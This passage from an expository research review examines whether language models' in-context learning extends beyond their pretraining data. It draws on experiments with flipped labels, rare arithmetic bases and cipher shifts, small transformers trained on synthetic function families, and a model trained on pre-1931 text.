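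On some datasets, such as one for sorting questions by type, the models showed no clear sign of having recognised the task. They then tended to copy the label of whichever example most resembled the new input. If no example was similar, they tended to repeat the first label in the prompt. Copying from similar examples resembles the similarity-weighted sum in the gradient-descent account. Extra examples may therefore help simply because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match.

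### Competition with the prior

Recognition and learning may interfere with each other while a model is still in training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested several models, using 16 versions of each saved during pretraining and the final version. They measured recognition with random labels and learning with abstract labels, and counted competition whenever one score rose and the other fell, each by more than a point. Every model showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time.

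Models in which recognition and learning competed more intensely tended to be worse at in-context learning at the end of pretraining, with a correlation of −0.591. Larger models generally showed less competition, perhaps because they have room for both abilities. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions up to half the time, and the correlation rests on a small set of models with two clear exceptions. Two saved versions of a model, one good at recognition and the other at learning, could be combined to beat a single model more than twice as large.

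In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more strongly influenced by their priors when labelling the emotions in social media posts, although the work on flipped labels might suggest the opposite. A post could have several labels or none. In the main experiments, they gave GPT-3.5, two Llama 2 models and two smaller models up to 25 correctly labelled examples. They used each model's answers to prompts with random labels as a proxy for its prior.

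GPT-3.5's answers were much closer to this prior than to the human labels, and correct examples brought essentially no improvement. The larger Llama 2 model also stayed closer to its prior than the smaller one did. Using GPT-3.5's own earlier answers as the labels in the prompt nearly doubled its agreement with the labels. The model could therefore follow a labelling scheme that matched its prior, but it had difficulty following the annotators' scheme.

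The human labels may be part of the problem, because people disagree about emotions and the posts lack context. But a much smaller model fine-tuned on the datasets beat all the language models, so the labels contained a learnable pattern. The contrast with flipped sentiment labels probably arises because swapping two labels is a simple rule that a few examples make obvious, while a particular group's threshold for calling a tweet pessimistic is much harder to infer from 25 posts.

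### Longer prompts and newer tests

Kossen and colleagues could fit only a few thousand tokens into a prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave up to 8,192 examples to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens. With abstract labels for the sentiment of financial news, accuracy rose by 18.2 points as the number of examples grew from 32 to 2,048. When they reassigned the ordinary labels so that each had the wrong meaning, a few examples did not overcome the model's bias, but many examples brought accuracy close to its level with the original labels. The plateau in the earlier experiments was therefore probably due to the limits of those models and their short prompts.

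The same paper also has strong evidence for recognition. On competition mathematics, the researchers filled prompts with unsolved problems, followed by four worked examples to show the format. Gemini did at least as well with these prompts as with prompts that gave a human-written solution to every problem. The researchers suggest that the solutions added little because Gemini had seen so much mathematics in pretraining. On eight other reasoning tasks, Gemini averaged 77.1% with mostly unsolved problems and 83% when the prompts included solutions it had written that led to the correct answer. So one model can seem to recognise some tasks and learn others, depending on how much of each it already knows.

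More recent work still finds these difficulties. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports an experiment using yes-or-no questions with the answers swapped. Models struggled severely when only prompted, but did much better with methods that also trained them on the examples.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covers four models and nine families of tasks based on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Accuracy rose with more examples, and the choice of model and the wording of the prompt came to matter less. But the models did very differently on tasks that were formally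 similar, and they were sensitive to test items that differed from the examples, especially when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. de Wynter concludes that they pick up regularities in the prompt without reliably finding the general rule.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) similarly conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation of the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

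Most of the models in the label experiments are now several generations old, so the numbers are not a reliable guide to current systems. Of the older findings, the idea that labels hardly matter has held up worst. The finding that larger models make more use of new labels has held up better, at least for simple classification.

### Consequences for the first step of the argument

Models can learn abstract labels, follow flipped labels and tell apart two strangers' private messages. Recognising a task from pretraining does not by itself explain any of these abilities, so the first step is too narrow if "extending" priors means selecting such a task.

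Nearly every result above is consistent with a broader version of the step, in which "extending" includes giving new names to familiar distinctions, combining known tasks and copying from similar examples. Bonial and colleagues seem to mean something like this by extrapolation. But the broader version gives much less support to the conclusion that pretraining data limit what a model can solve, because a model that knows many distinctions could combine them into far more tasks than its pretraining text contains. Of these experiments, the one with recoded reviews comes closest to removing the familiar parts as well. Llama 2 failed that test, but the result covers only one model family with short prompts, and a simple classifier could barely learn the task either.

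## Does performance follow what is common in the pretraining data?

If models solve tasks by extending what they learned from pretraining text, they should do better on tasks that are common in that text. To test this, researchers need pairs of tasks that require the same reasoning but differ in how often they appear on the web.

To add 27 and 35 in base 10, we add 7 and 5 to make twelve, write 2, carry 1 and get 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine with three left over, so we write 3, carry 1 and get 63. The steps are the same except for the number at which we carry. A model that has learned column addition in general should get both sums right, while one that has mostly learned that 7 plus 5 ends in 2 will answer 62 both times. If accuracy is much lower in base 9, at least part of the model's skill is specific to base 10.

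### Common and rare numbers

Even within base 10, some numbers appear more often in pretraining data than others. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested three base models with up to 6 billion weights, whose pretraining text is public. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in that text, then asked the models for sums and products. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth of the numbers and the least common tenth.

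With two examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J, got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points between numbers that were common in the pretraining data and numbers that were rare. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. More examples barely changed either gap. In a harder version of the addition task, a "#" replaced the plus sign, so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from 2 to 16 examples raised accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but it also widened the gap from 18.1 to 38.5 points, because the extra examples helped most with the common numbers.

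Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and difficulty could also explain their result, since round numbers are both common and easier to multiply. That explanation works less well for 24 and 23, which seem about equally hard, yet GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24, the more common of the two. Niu et al. found a similar effect in a task with no arithmetic. Their models had to continue a repeating pattern of tokens and did worse when the tokens were rarer, although copying a rare token takes no more reasoning than copying a common one. The researchers estimated rarity from each token's position in the model's vocabulary list, which is only a rough guide.

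The "rare" numbers in the arithmetic tests still occurred millions of times in the pretraining text. The results therefore compare more familiar numbers with less familiar ones, and cannot show how a model performs on something absent from that text.

One exception was converting decades to years, which GPT-J did with 99.6% accuracy after eight examples, with no gap between common and rare numbers. Adding a zero works for any number, so the model may have found a rule it could apply equally well to all of them. Converting years to months requires multiplying by twelve, and the gap on that task was still 58.7 points after 16 examples. Frequency may matter most when a model has no reliable method for solving the task.

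### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of whole tasks. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, the simplest case, or of 3, which Julius Caesar used. The other 22 shifts are rare.

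The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got about half right with a shift of 13 and under 3% with every rare shift. A shift of 2 should be about as hard as a shift of 1 or 3, so difficulty cannot explain this pattern. Frequency does not fully explain it either, because 13 was the most common shift in the public web text the researchers searched. They used public text because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may contain a different mix of documents.

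Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 scored 76% when forming a word from the first letters of a list of words and 3% when using the second letters. It scored 33% on multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

The sorting experiment has the best control because it tests numbers as well as words. GPT-4 sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text than its reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. Its trouble with reverse alphabetical order therefore did not come from a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

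The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes's rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be enough to determine the answer. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several messages look possible, and the second factor favours the one that sounds most like normal English. In one example with a shift of 12, the correct message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

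Although these scores are low, McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do the harder ones. For most of the experiments they used the simplest prompts, which are adequate for comparing two tasks but are not designed to find the best score a model can reach.

### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 tests of what it calls counterfactual tasks, which change one usual convention. One test used base 9, and another had the model run code in an imaginary version of Python that counts items from one instead of zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all generally did worse when the convention changed.

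The addition test used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, chosen so that working in base 10 would give the wrong answer. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |
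| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |

To check whether GPT-4 understood base 9, the researchers asked it which number comes after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. It got 90% of these questions right, so it usually knew which task the prompt described and still made mistakes in doing it. This complicates the Bayesian account of in-context learning, which mainly explains how a model works out which task a prompt contains. Pretraining also seems to affect how well a model performs a task once it has identified it.

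GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, even though sums in base 8 have slightly more digits on average. Longer sums are therefore unlikely to be the main reason it found base 9 harder than base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are more common in text than bases 9 and 11, and Wu and colleagues think this is probably why all four models tended to do better in them.

By the definition used here, GPT-4 solved base-9 addition without any examples, since its score of 38.6% is far above what guessing would achieve on two-digit sums. The tested versions of Claude and PaLM 2 did not, scoring below 1% with the same prompts. Most of the other counterfactual scores were also above chance. When judging whether conclusions followed from premises, GPT-4 was 98.8% accurate if the premises agreed with common sense and 82.7% accurate if they contradicted it. A test of compass directions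 was a clear exception. When the prompt turned the map by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed the objects in a room correctly 9% of the time, although guessing would have got about 17%. It may have often kept to the usual directions despite the instructions.

The table supports the graded reading of the limit and gives some support to the cost reading. One example almost closed the gap for base 8, whereas base 9 still had a gap after sixteen. Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close it, because the gains were levelling off. The table can't test the absolute reading, which is about tasks missing from the data, because base 9 does appear on the web, as they note. Testing that reading requires experiments that remove data altogether.

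It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from pretraining, because GPT-4 was trained further afterwards, and that later data probably also contained more arithmetic in base 10 than in other bases.

### Procedures and answers

A model could do better on problems that are common in its pretraining data for two reasons. It may have memorised the answers to common questions, or it may have learned procedures from common kinds of worked solution. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these by estimating which pretraining documents had influenced particular responses from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

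The direct method would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which is far too expensive. The researchers approximated the result with an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is a document, θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the response, and L is the training loss on the document. H describes how the overall loss curves around the current weights, and ∇ is the gradient, or how a quantity changes as the weights change. The score estimates how much more probable the response would become if the document counted slightly more in training.

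They scored 5 million documents for their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations. They searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see if the answer appeared there. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They found it for only two mathematical questions with the smaller model and none with the larger. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

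The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that gave the method as a formula or code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

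The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it that could contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. The influence scores are approximations and ignore the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers also chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the findings may not apply to harder problems.

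That choice may explain why these results differ so much from those for GPT-J, which got only about 40% of multiplications right. A model with a reliable method depends less on having seen the particular numbers before.

If this is right, a prior includes procedures as well as facts and answers, and a procedure can work on inputs that never appeared in the data. But a procedure can also be narrow: GPT-4 could undo a shift of 3 but not reliably a shift of 2, so whatever it had learned about ciphers was not a general method for shifting letters. To predict whether a model will solve a new problem, we would therefore need to know both whether the problem was in the pretraining text and how general a procedure the model learned from similar problems.

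### Has the gap closed in reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do this well. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated many of the earlier comparisons on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. The gap between the original common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview was 100% accurate at forming words from first letters and 99.9% accurate with second letters.

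Any remaining gap would be hard to see with scores so close to perfect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden messages were less probable sentences. Across the cipher tests, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

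The rare tasks sometimes took more reasoning even when accuracy was the same. The model used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter words than on first-letter ones, and on the rare cipher than on the common one. For the other three pairs of tasks, the amounts were almost identical. The two differences fit the view that rare tasks take more effort to solve, in this case more reasoning instead of more examples.

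Later evidence is patchy. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the number base. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions on how to do a task. The method improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, and it also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting.

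In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits. They were studying repeated attempts rather than familiarity, but they found that similar accuracy on the first attempt could lead to very different success rates after many attempts. In future comparisons, a gap measured on single answers may therefore be a poor guide to the gap that remains when a model can try again.

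Nobody seems to have fully repeated the number-frequency, common-and-rare or counterfactual tests on the leading reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know exactly how far the gap has closed. Reusing the original questions would probably reveal little, since o1-preview was already close to perfect on several of them. A useful repeat would need harder problems and would need to compare the amount of reasoning as well as the number of correct answers.

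## Can examples in a prompt teach a task outside the pretraining distribution?

To test models on tasks that were certainly missing from their training data, researchers often train small transformers from scratch on numbers instead of web text. Each training sequence comes from a hidden function f and has the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

The network has to predict f(xₙ₊₁). Each function counts as a task, and the function changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can only succeed by using the examples. After training, the researchers fix the weights and test the network on functions they left out of training.

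How well a network handles functions it never saw in training depends a lot on how they relate to the functions it did see. Some networks fail on simple unseen functions, while others do as well on unseen functions as any method could.

### Functions outside the training families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined dense linear functions, which use all 20 inputs, with sparse ones, which use only two. After 16 examples in the prompt, a network trained on both kinds did about as well on each as a network trained only on that kind, so having to infer the kind of function from the prompt barely hurt its performance. But networks trained on only one kind did poorly on the other, even though both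 kinds are linear.

The researchers also trained a network on straight lines and waves of a single input, and it predicted both kinds well. They then showed it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. When either the line or the wave dominated, the network approximated the sum with a function of that kind, but when both mattered, its predictions were erratic. Unlike the relabelled film reviews, this task did not split into two familiar steps, because the network had to fit two unknown functions at once.

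Another test used waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 made up fewer than one in ten million, or about 100 of the billion training sequences. The networks handled moderately unusual frequencies but failed at the extremes. An ideal Bayesian predictor should handle the extremes too, because a few more examples in the prompt would outweigh even such a low prior. A positive prior is therefore not enough in practice, because a network may see too few cases of a rare task in training to learn it.

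### Enough variety in the training tasks

The most important evidence in the other direction comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs with added noise, y = w·x + noise, defined by its eight weights, w. They drew a fixed number of tasks, M, from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those. They then tested it on new draws from the same distribution, which were almost certain to differ from every training task.

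They compared the network with two predictors. The first considers only the M training tasks, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is Bayes's rule with the training list as the prior. No other predictor has a lower training loss, but it does badly on new tasks. The second predictor is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule to noisy data:

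ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression, which doesn't use a list of known tasks, is the best possible method when any task from the normal distribution might come up.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first predictor and could not solve new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

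The researchers then gave the network more sequences from each task without adding any tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data mostly brought the network closer to the predictor based on the training list. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the list-based predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled (from 8 to 16 to 32), whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

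Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had merely stored the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the tasks in the list-based predictor by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better.

These results refute the absolute reading if a model's pretraining support means only the tasks that occurred in its data. Under that definition, the new tasks had a prior probability of zero, but the network still solved them. This fits Azizian and Hasan's point that a network's prior can be broader than its training sample. However, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a limit defined by that distribution could still hold.

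Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that one network can contain both ways of inferring a task. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on rolls from a limited set of biased dice. For a familiar die, the network's internal state was a mixture of stored patterns, one per training die, each weighted by roughly the Bayesian probability of that die. For an unfamiliar die, the network relied on how often each face had come up so far, which it represented in a nearly separate set of internal directions. This second mechanism appeared only when the training set contained enough different dice.

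### Tasks beyond the training region

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of possible tasks out of training. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, and every weight vector had the same length, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. The researchers varied the cap's half-angle (the angle from the pole to the cap's edge) and tested the networks on tasks from all over the sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

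When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including close to the opposite pole. Adding noise to the outputs moved the threshold to about 135°, while changing the number of layers or inputs left it near 120°. The same kind of transition appeared in a classification task and in tests with small nonlinear functions, though not always at the same angle.

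The Bayesian predictor for a given cap can't choose a task outside it, so at best it picks the nearest task inside. The transformers did better in the excluded region because they hadn't learned to match this predictor. This flexibility reduced accuracy on familiar tasks when the prompt had few examples. In that setting, networks trained on narrow caps did better than ordinary least squares because their narrow prior was correct for those tasks, but networks trained on wide caps lost most of that advantage.

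Networks at the threshold had trained on most of the task space, because a cap with a half-angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions. The threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75% of the sphere. However, the tasks near the opposite pole were more than 50° from any training task. Networks trained on caps with a half-angle of 45°, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, also generalised somewhat beyond them.

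Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks to see how the size of the region interacts with the number of tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks only memorised them. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside that cap, but networks solved new tasks everywhere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain part of this pattern in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can solve a new linear task if the task lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning that scaling and adding the training tasks' weights can produce the new task's weights. Suppose some training tasks use only the first input and others only the second. The transformer can then solve a task that uses both, but it will fail on one that depends on a third input. Outside the span,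 the error depends on the angle between the new task and the training tasks.

The condition cannot be the whole explanation. Even a narrow cap contains tasks that span the entire space, yet Goddard and colleagues' networks trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network also could not predict a line plus a wave, although this is a sum of two functions it was trained on. The condition may work only within a single family of linear tasks, and a full-sized transformer may also need training tasks that are well spread out.

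The design of the network matters too. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems was brittle when the outputs came from a different distribution, though it should have been robust if it had learned ordinary gradient descent. A network of another design had 10,000 times less error on the same shift. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, propose a middle position, in which a network given an unfamiliar function behaves as if it took a kind of function from its training and fitted it to the examples by gradient descent. The prompt would then supply the particular numbers for a kind of function learned in pretraining. This fits most of the results above, including the failure on sums of lines and waves.

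### An unfamiliar instruction for a known task

A prompt can be unfamiliar to a model even if the task is not. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". A model may be able to draft replies but associate "revert" with undoing changes to code. The paper calls an instruction unsupported for a task if pretraining never paired the two, however common the words are.

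Applied literally, Bayes's rule would rule out the right task here, because the instruction has zero probability under it. But a network represents an instruction as a set of numbers, so one can move gradually from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one and follow how strongly the wording favours each task. Tong and colleagues extend these scores smoothly to the end of the path, where they stay finite. The odds of a wrong task against the right one are then roughly

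e^(c − κN)

where N is the number of examples, κ is the average evidence per example for the right task, and c collects everything that doesn't grow with N, including the prior and the misleading wording. An instruction that favours the wrong task by a million to one therefore costs about as much as a prior of one in a million, which seven clear examples outweighed in the film-review calculation.

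Their theorem bounds the error in the real model's answer probabilities by

β e^(−αN) + ε

with constants α and β that don't depend on N. The first term shrinks quickly as examples accumulate. The term ε is the gap between the real network and the idealised predictor, and nothing guarantees that it is small. The theorem assumes a finite set of tasks, examples that can distinguish between them, and one instruction used consistently throughout the prompt. If every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence can grow as fast as the useful evidence, and the guarantee no longer holds.

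The argument depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar wording misleads the model by only a finite amount. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the training data do not determine this amount. The assumption is plausible, since language models normally give every possible token a nonzero probability. But it also raises a doubt about the second half of their paper, which keeps the prior at exactly zero for any task absent from the training data. Raventós and colleagues' networks behaved as though such tasks had a positive prior.

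Tong and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving Qwen3-235B up to 50 examples of addition written with the wrong symbol. The model's confidence in the right answer recovered with more examples when "×" always stood for addition, but stayed low and unstable when the symbol varied between examples. Nobody knows whether Qwen's training data contained such uses of "×", so the experiment is more an analogy to the theorem than a test of it.

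The content of the examples matters as much as their number. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", whereas "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fits only "largest city". On a task that matched countries to sports, Qwen3-235B scored 20% with eight ambiguous examples and 60% with eight that fit only the intended rule.

In small transformers trained on three arithmetic tasks, answer probabilities differed from the theory's predictions by at most about 0.1 when the wording was close to a familiar instruction. When the wording was very far from anything familiar, the largest difference was 0.53 with one example and 0.56 with 64, so more examples did not bring the network closer to the theory there.

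### A new task as a chain of known ones

For a task with a prior of zero, examples cannot help the idealised Bayesian predictor. Tong and colleagues' way around this is to avoid selecting the task as a whole. Suppose the task is equivalent to K known subtasks carried out in order, and the prompt gives the plan and shows the intermediate results for each example. The model then only has to recognise and perform one known subtask at a time. The error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the steps:

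Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

A chain of ten steps, each with a 1% error rate, fails at most 10% of the time, but a single step that fails half the time can make the whole chain unreliable. Splitting a task further can make each step easier, but it also adds more steps that can fail.

The theorem assumes that someone supplies a correct plan. It does not cover how a model might find one, or whether reinforcement learning could teach it to. In its simplest form, the bound also assumes that a separate program calls the model afresh for each step and passes on only the information that step needs. If the model instead writes out all the steps in one text, earlier material can interfere with later steps, and the bound needs another term to account for this.

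The main experiment used arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The researchers trained small transformers on three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3. Applied in that order, they compute 2x − 1, which never appeared as a training task. Starting from 5, the steps give 6, 12 and 9. A second plan also reached the same answers in three steps, but its first two operations, "add 2" and "double and subtract 2", were missing from the training data too. The table shows how often each method gave a wrong answer.

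| Examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Three known steps | Three steps, two of them unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

Guessing would be wrong 94% of the time, so the direct method never solved the task by the definition used here. Results from the second plan show that writing intermediate steps is not enough by itself. The sum of the step errors also closely predicted the final error. With four examples, the sum was 7.4% and the final error was 7.2%.

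But these networks had trained on only three tasks. Given how many tasks Raventós and colleagues' networks needed before they could solve new ones, we would expect these to fail. This doesn't mean that a network with more varied training would fail too, and Tong and colleagues say their theory does not prove that transformers in general would fail in this way.

They also tested Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, on seven-digit addition. Compared with answering directly, the model did better when it followed a plan made of operations they had trained it to do, and worse when the plan included operations it hadn't practised. This supports the advice to build plans from steps the model can do reliably. It provides little evidence about tasks absent from the pretraining data, because the web contains plenty of seven-digit sums.

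### From number sequences to language

The experiments with numbers show that a transformer trained to predict the next item is not always limited to the tasks in its training data. They do not rule out a weaker limit, that new tasks must share enough structure with the old ones, since the successes with linear functions are all consistent with it.

This weaker limit is hard to apply to a language model. Web text surely contains many tasks, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that a moderate threshold for variety could explain how language models solve tasks quite unlike ordinary text. But they also note that nobody knows how to sort such text into tasks and count them. Their threshold rose with the number of inputs, which has no obvious equivalent in language. It is also unclear what the span of a set of written tasks would be, or the sum of two of them.

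Most of these networks also take in and predict exact numbers, while language models work with tokens. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model on numbers sorted into token-like bins, but could not get its training loss to fall much.

Yan and colleagues looked for related structure in 12 pretrained language models and found that information about the task in the prompt was concentrated in the middle layers. In an instruction-tuned model that had to infer which persona a prompt implied, the internal weights on the candidate personas shifted with the evidence much as Bayesian probabilities would. These findings suggest that language models share the mechanism the small transformers used for familiar dice, but are weaker evidence that they also have the mechanism for unfamiliar dice.

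## What happens when a subject is left out of the pretraining data?

Researchers who train a language model from scratch can leave a subject out of its training data and test what the model can still do. One method is to use only text written before the subject existed. For example, no book printed in 1930 contains Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. If pretraining data set an absolute limit on what a model can solve, a model trained only on such books could never write a working Python program, however many examples its prompt contained.

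### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained almost entirely on text from before 1931. Its training data consisted of 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

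The two collections differ in quality as well as date. Software transcribed the old text from scans and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on the raw transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. So when talkie does worse than its twin, transcription errors may be part of the reason. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on questions testing knowledge, but roughly half of that gap disappeared when the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

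The Python test used HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The prompt also contained several complete functions, chosen at random, as examples. The researchers tested pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web text, with increasing amounts of training computation. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

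This measure, called pass@100, is generous. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a problem right in 1% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of solving it by this measure.

Even so, the old-text models did far worse than the web models, which solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slightly changed version of an example in the prompt.

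Random guessing would almost never produce a working program, so by the definition used here, these models did solve some Python problems. But a procedure that copied a function from the prompt and changed one symbol at random might also solve a few problems in 100 attempts. The models would have to score higher than this procedure to show that they learned something about Python.

### The cipher problem

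The most interesting success is a program that decodes a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the encoding rule is

new letter = (old letter + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" keeps only the remainder, so that the alphabet starts again after "z". The letter "y" is number 24, which becomes 29 and then 3, or "d". The model repeated the encoding function with a minus sign in place of the plus sign. Its function takes "d" back to 3 − 5 = −2, which Python converts to 24, or "y".

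Levine and colleagues say that the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model had to connect "decode" with undoing a step, and undoing addition with subtraction, in a notation that was not in its training text. Both connections were available in 1930, since books already discussed ciphers and arithmetic. The success is therefore a good example of extending priors in the broad sense, by applying familiar ideas to unfamiliar symbols.

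It is weaker evidence that the model understood the program. In some other languages, such as C, the remainder of −2 is −2, and the same edit would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet. The model had no information about which convention Python uses, so its success was partly luck. It also had 100 attempts, and Levine and colleagues do not report how many worked. Replacing a plus with a minus is one of the first changes a model making small edits would likely try.

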